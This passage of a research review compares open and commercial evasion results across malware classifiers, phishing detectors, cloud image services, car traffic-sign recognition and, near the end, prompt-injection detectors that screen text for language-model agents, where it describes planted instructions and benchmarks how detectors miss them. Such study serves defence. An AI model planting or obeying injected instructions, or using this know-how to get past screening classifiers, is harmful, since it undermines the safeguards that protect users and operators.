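For the grey-box attack, the researchers trained substitute networks, with different numbers and sizes of layers, on files outside the original training set. They labelled these files with verdicts from either the original network or the full Kaspersky product. Files prepared using the substitutes evaded the original network about as often as in the white-box attack, and sometimes more often, although the attack needed more steps.

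This is far more transfer than Suciu and colleagues found between copies of MalConv. Kaspersky's substitutes used exactly the same features as the target and were trained on verdicts from the target or the product. The attack could also continue after it had fooled the substitute. All three conditions favour transfer, and an outsider who prepares files on EMBER usually has only the third.

The results also apply more to feature vectors than to programs. Kaspersky limited the changes to ones that should be possible in a real file, but it doesn't report building and running the altered programs. A real string also turns on several bits, while the attack turned on only the most useful one. Kaspersky says the other bits would have almost no effect in practice, but gives no figures.

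Kaspersky then tried several protections:

- It trained a second network on the scores of the first, a method called distillation. The attack still fooled it easily.
- It added random sections and strings to the training files, so that the network would get used to additions. This did not help either.
- It scored each file many times while randomly switching off parts of the network. The scores of altered files varied more, and a cut-off on this variation caught 50% of them while wrongly marking about 10% of the originals.

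The last test compared altered malware with unaltered malware. Kaspersky doesn't say how many harmless files the cut-off would flag, which a company that accepts one false alarm in 100,000 would need to know. Kaspersky also suggested monotonic networks but reported no test of them. Microsoft had been using monotonic models for over two years by then.

The 89% evasion rate is more credible than most company statements because a vendor gains little by publishing such a result for a model like its own. Alexey Antonov, Kaspersky's lead data scientist, says in the company's *Artificial intelligence* that these weaknesses are hard to fix and that no universal protection exists.

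Kaspersky gives less evidence for its claims about complete products. It says that fooling the network won't by itself get malware past its products, because they also use behavioural detection, cloud data and human analysts. The network detected only about 60% of what the full product did, so the other components catch a lot of ordinary malware. But Kaspersky doesn't report scanning the altered files with the full product, which would have tested the claim.

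Kaspersky also presumed that its competitors' models were vulnerable, citing attacks on public models and research on transfer in other fields. It had just criticised others for relying on public models, yet it drew this conclusion about commercial classifiers from the same kind of evidence. Its own experiment makes the conclusion more plausible, at least for networks with similar features.

### Secrecy and the lack of published tests

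Academics often argue that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend white-box tests wherever possible. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this view, a vendor should assume that attackers will eventually obtain its model and should want to know how it performs when they do.

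CrowdStrike names "hiding defender capabilities from attackers" as one of the barriers to releasing data. Experiments give this concern some support. Song and colleagues' attack did far better when they ran it directly against products than when they reused files that had evaded an open model. Keeping the model secret forced the attacker to do more work and to query the product, which a vendor might notice.

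Two experiments, however, suggest that hiding a model's features protects it more than hiding its weights, although the experiments differ in many ways. In Kaspersky's grey-box test, the attacker knew the features but not the network, and did as well as with full access. In Rigaki and Garcia's test, the attacker used EMBER's features to build models that imitated products' verdicts, and these were no better for preparing attacks than open models. But features are hard to hide when the customer's computer calculates them.

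Sophos argued for more openness when it released the SOREL-20M dataset. It responded to concerns that attackers might use the dataset by saying that they have easier sources of malware and that public attack tools make defenders stronger. But the release posed little risk to Sophos's own product because it used a standard set of features that was already public. Neither side of the debate can cite a major vendor that has published its current production classifier for researchers to attack.

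Vendors also accuse one another of making claims nobody can check. Kaspersky's *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3* (2016) warned customers about unknown companies that advertise artificial intelligence without independent test results. Comodo (2018) accused other antivirus companies of exaggerating their detection and bluffing about AI. Both companies were criticising competitors, so their accusations are weak evidence about any particular product.

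Independent tests may not fill the gap for robustness. AMTSO, the industry's testing standards body, says in its *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) that, to protect the public, testers must not create new malware. On a strict reading, this would rule out the altered files that a robustness test needs. VirusTotal's terms also prohibited antivirus testing. A researcher can still buy a product and attack it in a laboratory, but the result won't isolate the classifier's robustness from that of the rest of the product.

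### Academics on their own field

Arp and colleagues criticize academic research much more sharply than most vendors do. They chose 30 papers on machine learning and security from the four leading security conferences over ten years, and checked each for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read every paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table shows the five most common mistakes.

| Problem | Share of papers at least partly affected |
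|---|---|
| Data that doesn't represent the real problem (sampling bias) | 90% |
| Training with information unavailable in practice (data snooping) | 73% |
| Testing only in a laboratory, without discussing the limits | over 50% |
| Ignoring or misjudging attacks on the model itself | over 50% |
| Unsuitable measures of performance | over 50% |

Each of the 30 papers had at least three of the ten problems, and the papers discussed the problems they had in only 22% of cases. The reviewers work in the field themselves, and one of the 30 papers is the one that introduced DREBIN, on which Arp was lead author. The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, and the papers cover topics from malware to website fingerprinting, so the percentages don't apply precisely to malware research.

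Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 135 they contacted, 49 replied, and 92% of these agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is common in security papers. Agreement with the findings on specific problems averaged 63%.

Sampling bias can inflate a classifier's measured detection rate, as Arp and colleagues showed with Android apps. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's official store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, a mix that researchers can easily produce by accident when they draw on a large public collection. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store. A classifier with DREBIN's features detected 96.4% of the malware in the first set but 84.6% in the second. For a classifier that used sequences of program instructions, the rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. The first classifier had partly learned where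 apps came from, since one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store.

An attacker could add that address to a malicious app, and a robustness test would correctly show a weakness in the open model. A vendor's classifier might not have this weakness if its malicious and harmless training apps came from the same stores. The open result would then overstate the product's weakness because of how the researchers collected their data.

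Open data can also make a model look too robust. Arp and colleagues say that researchers must not remove files with uncertain labels from a test set, but the first EMBER left out files that only some engines flagged. Such files probably score closer to the threshold than obvious malware, so an attacker would need smaller changes to get them past the model. As a dataset becomes more popular, researchers also learn which methods work on it, so even a new method has indirectly benefited from the test data. This may have affected rankings of defences on EMBER, and Arp and colleagues recommend adding tests on more recent data.

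### Which claims hold up

Published experiments support the vendors' claim that an open model's evasion rate is not the same as a commercial product's. They also support the academics' claim that training on a vendor's data doesn't remove weaknesses that come from a model's design and features. Kaspersky's network is the clearest example of such weaknesses, and the byte-reading networks trained on FireEye's data are another. The two claims are compatible, although each side tends to mention only one.

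The evidence supports the stronger versions of these claims less well. If vendors mean that products are always harder to evade than open models, Fleshman and colleagues' results with random changes and *MalwareTotal*'s results against ESET are counterexamples. If academics mean that files altered to fool an open model will generally fool products too, most of the transfer tests contradict them. Secrecy is a weak defence against someone who can query the product, but it reduces transfer from open models.

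Tests partly support the claim that products have other layers of defence. In Song and colleagues' small test, other layers stopped the altered ransomware, although one product needed an internet connection. In Rigaki and Garcia's test, the benefit of a connection varied widely between products.

Outsiders can't test some of the most important claims. They don't know whether MalwareScore aged at the same rate as EMBER, or which improvements in Falcon came from EMBER. CrowdStrike says in *Leveraging the Dark Side* that it generates large numbers of altered malware samples and trains its models on them, and that this significantly improves detection of this kind of evasion. Gimenez and colleagues' results with training on altered files make that plausible, but He and colleagues found that such training did little against an attack not used in training. To show how much the training helps, CrowdStrike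 would have to publish evasion rates for the same model with and without the training, at the same false-positive rate and against attacks left out of the training data.

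## Detectors observed in use

Laboratory tests start with malware that researchers chose, whereas a detector in use has to judge whatever gets past the product's other layers, and attackers choose their own methods. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of these differences in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, using records from an antivirus company's customers.

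### Behaviour in sandboxes and on customers' machines

Kaya and colleagues studied behavioural detectors, which judge a program by what it does when it runs, such as creating files or starting other programs. The list of these actions is called a trace. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, where they can run thousands of programs, but a product has to use the trace from the customer's own computer.

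The customer data had about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, recorded on Windows machines in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The vendor's earlier layers couldn't classify any of these programs, so the malicious ones ran and infected real machines. For the sandbox data, Kaya and colleagues took file hashes from public collections, including EMBER and SOREL-20M, and downloaded traces that Tencent's and VirusTotal's commercial sandboxes had recorded at the time. This gave them traces for about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs.

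They trained three published types of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The n-gram model detects short sequences of actions, the attention model learns which actions in a trace are relevant to one another, and the hybrid combines attention with sliding filters like MalConv's. The table shows the share of malware detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

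| Trained on | Tested on | N-gram | Hybrid | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Tencent sandbox | Customers' machines | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Customers' machines | Customers' machines | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

These figures slightly overstate performance, because each averages the 20 versions of a model that did best on that row's test set. A researcher who had only Tencent's traces would have picked the versions that did best on those traces. The n-gram versions picked that way detected 11.2% of the malware on customers' machines.

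The n-gram model is ahead in every row, but whether a researcher could have predicted this from laboratory results depends on which sandbox supplied the traces. With Tencent's traces alone, the model that did best in the laboratory also did best on customers' machines. With VirusTotal's traces alone, the n-gram model scored higher than the attention model in the laboratory (92.6% to 90.8%) but lower on customers' machines (7.5% to 11.4%). When models are this close in the laboratory, their ranking is a poor guide to which will work better in use.

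### Why detection fell

Much of the loss came from the different mix of malware on customers' machines. When Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test to match the proportions of malware families on those machines, the n-gram model's detection rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although the model and the sandbox were the same. Malware that fits no known family made up 23.8% of the customers' malware but only 4.8% of the sandbox malware, and the model detected just 38.4% of it even in the sandbox.

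Open datasets often leave out such difficult files. When Kaya and colleagues dropped programs flagged by 1 to 19 antivirus engines, the detection rate of the model trained and tested on customers' machines rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. The labelling rule for the first EMBER dataset excluded even more.

The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Their most common publisher was Microsoft, and nearly all of its programs were Windows Defender updates, which change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does. When these updates were the only harmless files, the AUC of the model trained on customers' traces fell from 87.5% to 62.6%.

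Models trained on sandbox data also learned patterns that held only in the sandbox. A file name associated with the Sogou browser appeared in 9% of the programs in Tencent's training data, and all of those programs were malicious. On customers' machines, it appeared in 0.2% of programs, and none of those were malicious. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 such patterns, which seem to come from the software installed on each sandbox.

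Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops early, so the models also learned to treat very short traces as suspicious. On customers' machines, short traces were no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. The malware authors were trying to avoid analysis, not to mislead a classifier, but they still damaged its training data.

Programs behave differently from one computer to another. On a scale where 0 means identical, traces of the WannaCry ransomware differed by an average of 0.16 within Tencent's sandbox and 0.44 between customers' machines. The sandbox data used to train detectors contained too little of this variation. These detectors performed badly from the first day, whereas detectors tested on open datasets get worse over months or years.

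### How much better data helped

Training on customers' traces closed about two-fifths of the gap between 16.7% and 95%. Further improvements added little. One was to replace yes-or-no labels with partial ones for files on which engines disagreed:

label = min((d / 20)^0.75, 1)

Here d is the number of engines that flag the file, so a file that five engines flag counts as about 35% malicious. Labeling files this way raised the n-gram model's detection from 49.5% to 50.6%. Training the model to give similar internal representations to different traces of the same program raised detection to 51.8%.

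For the model trained in Tencent's sandbox, matching the mix of malware families on customers' machines raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%, and pairing traces from the two sandboxes raised it to 21.6%. Someone without customer data would have to guess the mix of families. Giving every family equal weight, which requires no customer data, lowered detection to 15.9%.

A vendor could probably do better, because the customer training set had only about 500 malicious programs. In a separate test, Kaya and colleagues used a quarter, half and all of the data, and detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46%. They doubt more data would close the gap. If each doubling kept adding five points, reaching 95% would take about a thousand times as much data. A large vendor may have that much, but three measurements are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

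A weak last layer lowers the whole product's detection rate by less than these figures suggest. Suppose the earlier layers stop 95% of malware. If the behavioural detector catches 95% of the rest, the product misses 0.25% of all malware. If it catches half, the product misses 2.5%. That is still a 97.5% detection rate, but customers suffer ten times as many infections as the sandbox result would predict.

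Kaya and colleagues expect that attackers could also evade these models by adding dummy actions to a program, but they didn't test this, so their results give no evasion rate. The results do show that a detector can fail badly without an attack, and a robustness test that starts from easily detected sandbox malware would not reveal such failures.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

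For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson, who co-created EMBER, and colleagues, including people from Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning.

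Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a phishing detector used at a company they call Sigma. It compares a web page's appearance with pages from well-known brands. A page that looks like PayPal's but isn't one of PayPal's known pages is probably phishing. If the detector is very confident that a page imitates a brand, it treats the page as phishing. If its confidence is low, it lets the page through. It sends pages in between to a queue for analysts.

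In July 2022, the company that supplied Apruzzese and colleagues had about 9,000 phishing pages on which its detector was uncertain. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the remainder more closely and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Attackers had got these past the detector with simple, decades-old tricks, such as changing how a brand's name looks. Some phishing pages have shown Facebook's name in capitals and a different typeface, which hardly bothers a human reader. A later talk by two of the researchers, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (Robust Intelligence), counts 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

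The researchers found no sign of gradient attacks among these pages, but the queue is a poor place to look for them. An attacker with a good surrogate would push a page's score as low as possible, as Demontis and colleagues did in their transfer experiments. In a system like Sigma's, that page would fall below the lower threshold, and the detector would let it through without showing it to an analyst. The queue collects pages that only partly evaded the detector. The evasion rate also can't be calculated from the 9,000 pages without knowing how many others the detector caught and how many it confidently missed.

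A phishing page that gets past the detector may still fail to fool its victim. Draganovic and colleagues showed some of Sigma's uncertain pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. A few well-made pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most users easily recognised others. A company that counts every missed page equally could therefore put effort into pages that do little harm.

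### Attackers who can't see the result

Another case study by Apruzzese and colleagues describes how Facebook detects spam with a four-layer system. Each layer combines machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few posts reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Facebook's response can be delayed, and a spammer may not know what triggered it. This makes it hard to run an attack like MAB-Malware, which relies on the detector's verdicts.

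Attackers can easily get those verdicts from antivirus software they install themselves, so Facebook's experience applies more to cloud services than to a file scanner on a customer's computer.

The researchers also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Robustness papers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a person's time can matter more.

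### When a worst-case score predicts losses

A gradient attack with full access to a model measures roughly the worst that an attacker could do within certain limits. A vendor's losses depend on what attackers actually do:

share missed in use = sum over all tactics of (share of attacks using the tactic × share of those attacks missed)

Suppose detector A misses 90% of gradient attacks and 10% of simple ones, while detector B misses 40% and 20%. B is better in the worst case, but if only 1% of attacks use gradients, A misses 10.8% of all attacks and B misses 20.2%. B misses fewer attacks overall only if more than one in six uses gradients.

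Apruzzese and colleagues argue that practitioners give worst-case attacks low priority for economic reasons. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not calculating an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already get through.

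The usual reply is that attackers will change their methods once the simple ones stop working. Suppose a simple attack costs $1 and works 10% of the time, while a gradient attack costs $20 and works 90% of the time. The average cost per success is $10 for the simple attack and about $22 for the gradient attack. If the vendor cuts the simple attack's success rate to 2%, the simple attack costs $50 per success and the gradient attack becomes cheaper. The mix of attacks in last year's logs would then be a bad basis for choosing next year's detector. Public attack tools may also lower the engineering cost that Berlin describes.

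Phishing provides evidence that attackers adapt. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that had passed every commercial filter at five companies. Security products often treat newly registered websites as suspicious, because phishers used to send their emails around the time a site went up, but most of the sites in this study had been registered long before the emails arrived. Some attackers hid links in QR codes, which victims scan with phones outside the company's defences, and some exploited a bug that kept email filters from extracting the link from the code.

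None of these methods needs a gradient, so evidence that attackers adapt doesn't yet show that they are moving to gradient attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes instead of using gradients and keep whichever works best, which would be an intermediate step. MAB-Malware succeeded against products with a search of this general kind, so attackers could still exploit the same weakness with a simpler search, even if a vendor dismisses gradient attacks as unrealistic.

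Some later statements about real attackers add less evidence than they seem to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and reports no new search.

### What practitioners say they have seen

Surveys could reveal attacks that companies never publish. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously. The answers indicate that evasion and poisoning (tampering with training data) happen in practice, but participants seemed more concerned about ordinary security problems, such as botnets and access control. Grosse and colleagues also cite an earlier set of 15 interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks.

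The sample provides little evidence about security classifiers in particular. Only 10.8% of participants, or about 15 people, worked for IT security organisations, and fewer than a third said they knew about attacks on machine learning. Participants also confused attacks with ordinary malfunctions, so some may have reported malfunctions as attacks or failed to recognise real attacks.

Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests machine learning against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, hadn't met the problem or thought it irrelevant to their field. Another declined because of confidentiality. The survey overstates how common attacks are if many others stayed away for the same reasons as the nine, and understates it if many stayed away because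 of confidentiality.

Other surveys mostly measure preparation for attacks and concern about them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) found that most of 28 organisations lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models, so they could have been attacked without knowing it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) examines whether professionals' backgrounds influence how much they worry about attacks. Grosse and colleagues had already found that people who know more about these attacks worry about them more. A rise in concern could therefore mean only that more people have read the research.

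### Attacks missing from the records

Companies can count only the evasions that somebody notices. Each month, the five companies in Boulila and colleagues' study receive over 60 million emails, their filters remove 17%, and employees report about 14,000 of the rest as suspicious. In ten months, the researchers collected 1,551 reported messages that analysts confirmed as malicious. The filters missed about 7,800 malicious messages if employees report one in five, and about 78,000 if they report one in 50. The most convincing messages are probably the least likely to be reported, so the sample may understate attackers' skill.

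Kaya and colleagues partly avoid this problem. The vendor had recorded the behaviour of every program that its earlier layers couldn't classify, and the researchers labelled the test programs in 2022, four years later. This revealed malware that the vendor had missed at the time. But they counted a program as malicious only if more than five engines flagged it by then. Malware flagged by five or fewer was labelled harmless, so if a detector caught it, that would have counted as a false alarm.

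Each of these studies also depends on a small number of companies. All of Kaya and colleagues' customer data came from one vendor and from 2018. The phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' study came from one company, and the people who described Facebook's defences included a Meta employee. Another vendor could have different customers, attackers and earlier layers.

Outsiders can seldom repeat the work. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get their pages, and Kaya and colleagues aren't allowed to share the customer traces. As a compromise that other vendors could copy, anyone can send Kaya and colleagues a trained detector, and they will run it on the customer data and return a detailed report.

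## Commercial classifiers outside malware detection

Antivirus testers can't easily separate a product's classifier from the hash lists, signatures and behavioural rules around it. Some other commercial classifiers are easier to examine. A cloud image service, for example, returns the labels its classifier assigns to a picture, with a confidence score for each, so a tester can check directly whether a picture altered to fool an open model also fools the service.

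### Photographs sent to cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues ran this test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They trained open image classifiers of several designs and depths on ten ImageNet classes and attacked them with nine methods. They altered the same 200 photographs in each of the resulting 180 settings.

The services don't use ImageNet's classes, so the researchers matched the labels by hand. For example, they counted "sports" as a correct label for a baseball. They also ignored labels that a service returned with low confidence. The table shows average results for their main group of surrogates, a family of networks called ResNets.

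| Service | Correct label lost | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first because a service can return both the right and the wrong label for the same picture. The first column includes any pictures that the service mislabeled before they were altered, which an evasion rate would exclude. In a second experiment, three of the services classified faces as male or female and mislabeled 3% to 12% of the altered pictures.

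These averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, and many settings work poorly. Mao and colleagues got better results than these averages with a much cruder method. They shifted every colour value up or down at random by a fixed amount, and tried again until the surrogate misclassified the picture. Google no longer returned the correct label for 39.1% of these pictures, Baidu for 36.7%, Alibaba for 25.4% and Amazon for 16.5%. The surrogate only helped to select the noise, so the services may just classify noisy pictures poorly, much as some antivirus engines seem to be weak against any added content. Testing unselected noise of the same size would show how much the surrogate contributed.

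Mao and colleagues also checked six conclusions from laboratory research. One held, two held in part and three failed. Attacks that take a single step along the surrogate's gradient transferred better than more elaborate ones, as earlier work had found. The researchers think an attack transfers less well if it uses too much information about one surrogate. A laboratory study had found one family of surrogates clearly best, but no family was best against the services. Pushing the surrogate's raw scores further towards the wrong answer didn't reliably help either.

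Mao and colleagues also reject Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler surrogates work better, though the evidence against it is mixed. On object images, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well. In another family of networks, the 16-layer one beat those with 11, 13 and 19 layers by about 8 percentage points, which could be a peculiarity of that network. On face images, the shallowest ResNet did best, as Demontis and colleagues would predict. The two teams also define simplicity differently, Mao and colleagues by the number of layers and Demontis and colleagues by the variability of the loss.

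The services and the attacks have changed since 2022, and newer tests report far more transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) tested three attacks on 50 photographs that Baidu and Alibaba had originally labelled correctly. The attacks fooled the services 74% to 86% of the time and other open models 75% to 85% of the time. The open result was a good estimate of the commercial one in this test, although with only 50 photographs each rate could be off by about ten points.

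*S4ST* (2024) set a harder task: making Google's, Microsoft's and Baidu's services return a particular wrong label. Pictures altered using one open network succeeded 69.6% of the time, and those altered using several succeeded 91.7% of the time. The test counts a success even if the service also returns the correct label. On Google's service alone, *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports success rates of 35% for an earlier method and up to 70% for a newer one. General weakness to noise can't explain these results, because noise would rarely produce the label the attacker chose. Unaltered pictures never produced that label in a check on Baidu's service. These results are much stronger evidence than any of the antivirus tests that adversarial examples transfer to a commercial classifier.

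Rankings of attacks were less stable. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), an attack from 2018 left Alibaba's service with 44.8% accuracy and Huawei's with 25.0%. An attack from 2022 was much stronger against Alibaba's service, leaving 22.6%, but much weaker against Huawei's, leaving 47.2%. Testing only one of these services would therefore have given the wrong ranking of the two attacks for the other.

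### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. Researchers have designed stickers and posters that make publicly available sign detectors miss a real sign or detect a fake one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but tests on commercial systems usually covered a single car model.

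Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands. They rebuilt three published attacks designed to make a detector miss a sign, prepared each attack separately on two open detectors, and applied the results to a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Not every car recognizes both signs, so the tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

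Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for altered signs tested on other open models. Both fooled the same car's stop-sign detection on all three runs. One used an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so this car was easier to fool with it than the open models had been. But the car read every altered speed limit sign correctly. Another attack had fooled an unnamed commercial car in earlier research but failed on all four cars in this test.

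Each combination had only three runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. A few of the 28 combinations that failed could therefore work occasionally, but the attacks clearly didn't work against these cars in general.

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the reason lay outside the sign detector. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. These cars store a detected sign and its location until they have driven past it, whereas the open detectors process each video frame separately.

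Researchers usually report the share of frames in which an attack works, but with a memory that share no longer shows whether the attack succeeds. To hide a sign, the attacker must fool the detector the whole way, because one correct detection is enough for the car to store it. To show the car a fake sign, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the approach to the sign consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in stretch i with probability fᵢ, then

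chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five stretches of road. The usual measure gives it a 50% success rate, both for hiding a sign and for faking one. If the system remembers every sign it detects, the attack hides a sign only 3% of the time, because it must work in all five stretches. It shows a fake sign 97% of the time, because it has to work in only one.

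On open models, this measure lowered the average transfer rate of the three hiding attacks from 39.1% to 12.6%. It also reversed the ranking of a hiding attack and a faking attack proposed in one of the original papers. The hiding attack looked more effective by the usual measure, but with memory taken into account it transferred to other open models 12.4% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the faking attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97% success with fake signs on two commercial vehicles, although it used a new attack, so the memory may not be the only reason for the high rate.

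The memory doesn't fully explain the results on the four cars, though. The only car without a memory resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled had one. Differences between the cars' detectors must therefore matter too.

The low test speed also favoured the cars, because a slow car has more time to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. If an attack works 90% of the time in each one-second stretch, the formula gives it an 81% chance of hiding the sign for two seconds and a 25% chance for 13. The formula probably underestimates the attacker's chances over several stretches, because it treats them as independent, and a sticker that works at one distance may well work at the next. Even so, the attacks might do better at normal speeds.

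### Detectors that screen text for language models

Some language models act as agents, using software tools to read emails, web pages or databases and then acting on what they find. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Many developers therefore use a small classifier to screen the text first. Meta and the security company ProtectAI publish classifiers that anyone can download, while other companies sell access to closed services.

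Classifiers that detect attacks in text are usually trained and tested on different parts of the same datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin collected 105,000 texts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers on the internal signals of open language models. With the usual split, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the chance that a random attack scores below a random harmless text rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

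Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can label their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. But the gap remained when Fomin looked only at datasets that contain both kinds of text, so dataset recognition can't fully explain it.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen downloadable detectors, including Meta's and ProtectAI's, on three benchmarks. In BIPIA, the attacks are in emails, tables and programming answers. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the records and messages that an agent's tools return. The table shows results for five of the detectors. Liu measured detection rates with each detector set to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same test, and false-positive rates at the detectors' default settings.

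| Detector | Detected: BIPIA | Detected: AgentDojo | Detected: τ-bench | False positives: AgentDojo / τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% / 11.0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% / 66.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% / 46.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% / 0.7% |

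Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, which explains PIGuard's lead on BIPIA. Training on an attack's wording alone helped much less than training on the attack in context. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short, separate prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

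A detector's rank for catching attacks on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. The correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relationship, was 0.01 for BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 for the two agent benchmarks. Rankings by false positives were more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. A developer could therefore use one agent benchmark to rule out detectors with too many false positives, but not to pick the one that catches the most attacks.

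Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that Prompt Guard 2 did better on AgentDojo than openly available competitors. Liu's results support this for older competitors, but several 2026 detectors have overtaken Prompt Guard 2. On BIPIA, it caught fewer attacks than Meta's first version, which caught 36.0%. An update can therefore improve a product on one kind of text and weaken it on another. *PromptShield* (2025) found that the first version also did poorly at low false-positive rates, catching 22.8% of attacks while flagging about 3% of harmless texts.

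Outsiders can't easily run the same comparison on closed services, because they don't know which datasets the vendors trained on. Even for downloadable detectors, they often have to guess. For example, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) treats a public set of jailbreak prompts as similar to the detectors' training data and BIPIA as different from it.

Two tests of Microsoft's closed services provide rough evidence. On public datasets, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that Azure AI Content Safety caught 58.5% of attacks, and the paper's accuracy and precision figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. On a newly written dataset, *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) found that Azure Prompt Shield caught 36.4% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of harmless prompts. The services did worse on the new data by both measures, as would be expected if they had been trained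 on public datasets. But the new prompts may be harder, and the two tests may have used different versions or settings.

Accuracy would have exaggerated this difference because, like F1, it depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Accuracy was 98.3% in the first test, where about 3% of the prompts were attacks, and 50.2% in the second, where 76% were.

The best closed service in the second test, Lakera Guard, caught 50.1% of attacks and flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts. When the researchers added the application's own instructions to each prompt, it caught 70.9% of attacks but flagged 14.0% of harmless prompts. The instructions may only have made it more likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not.

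Open models that screen for harmful requests more generally also perform worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts from outside public benchmarks. All of these tests used fixed attacks, but Fomin cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them.

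### How the three fields compare with malware

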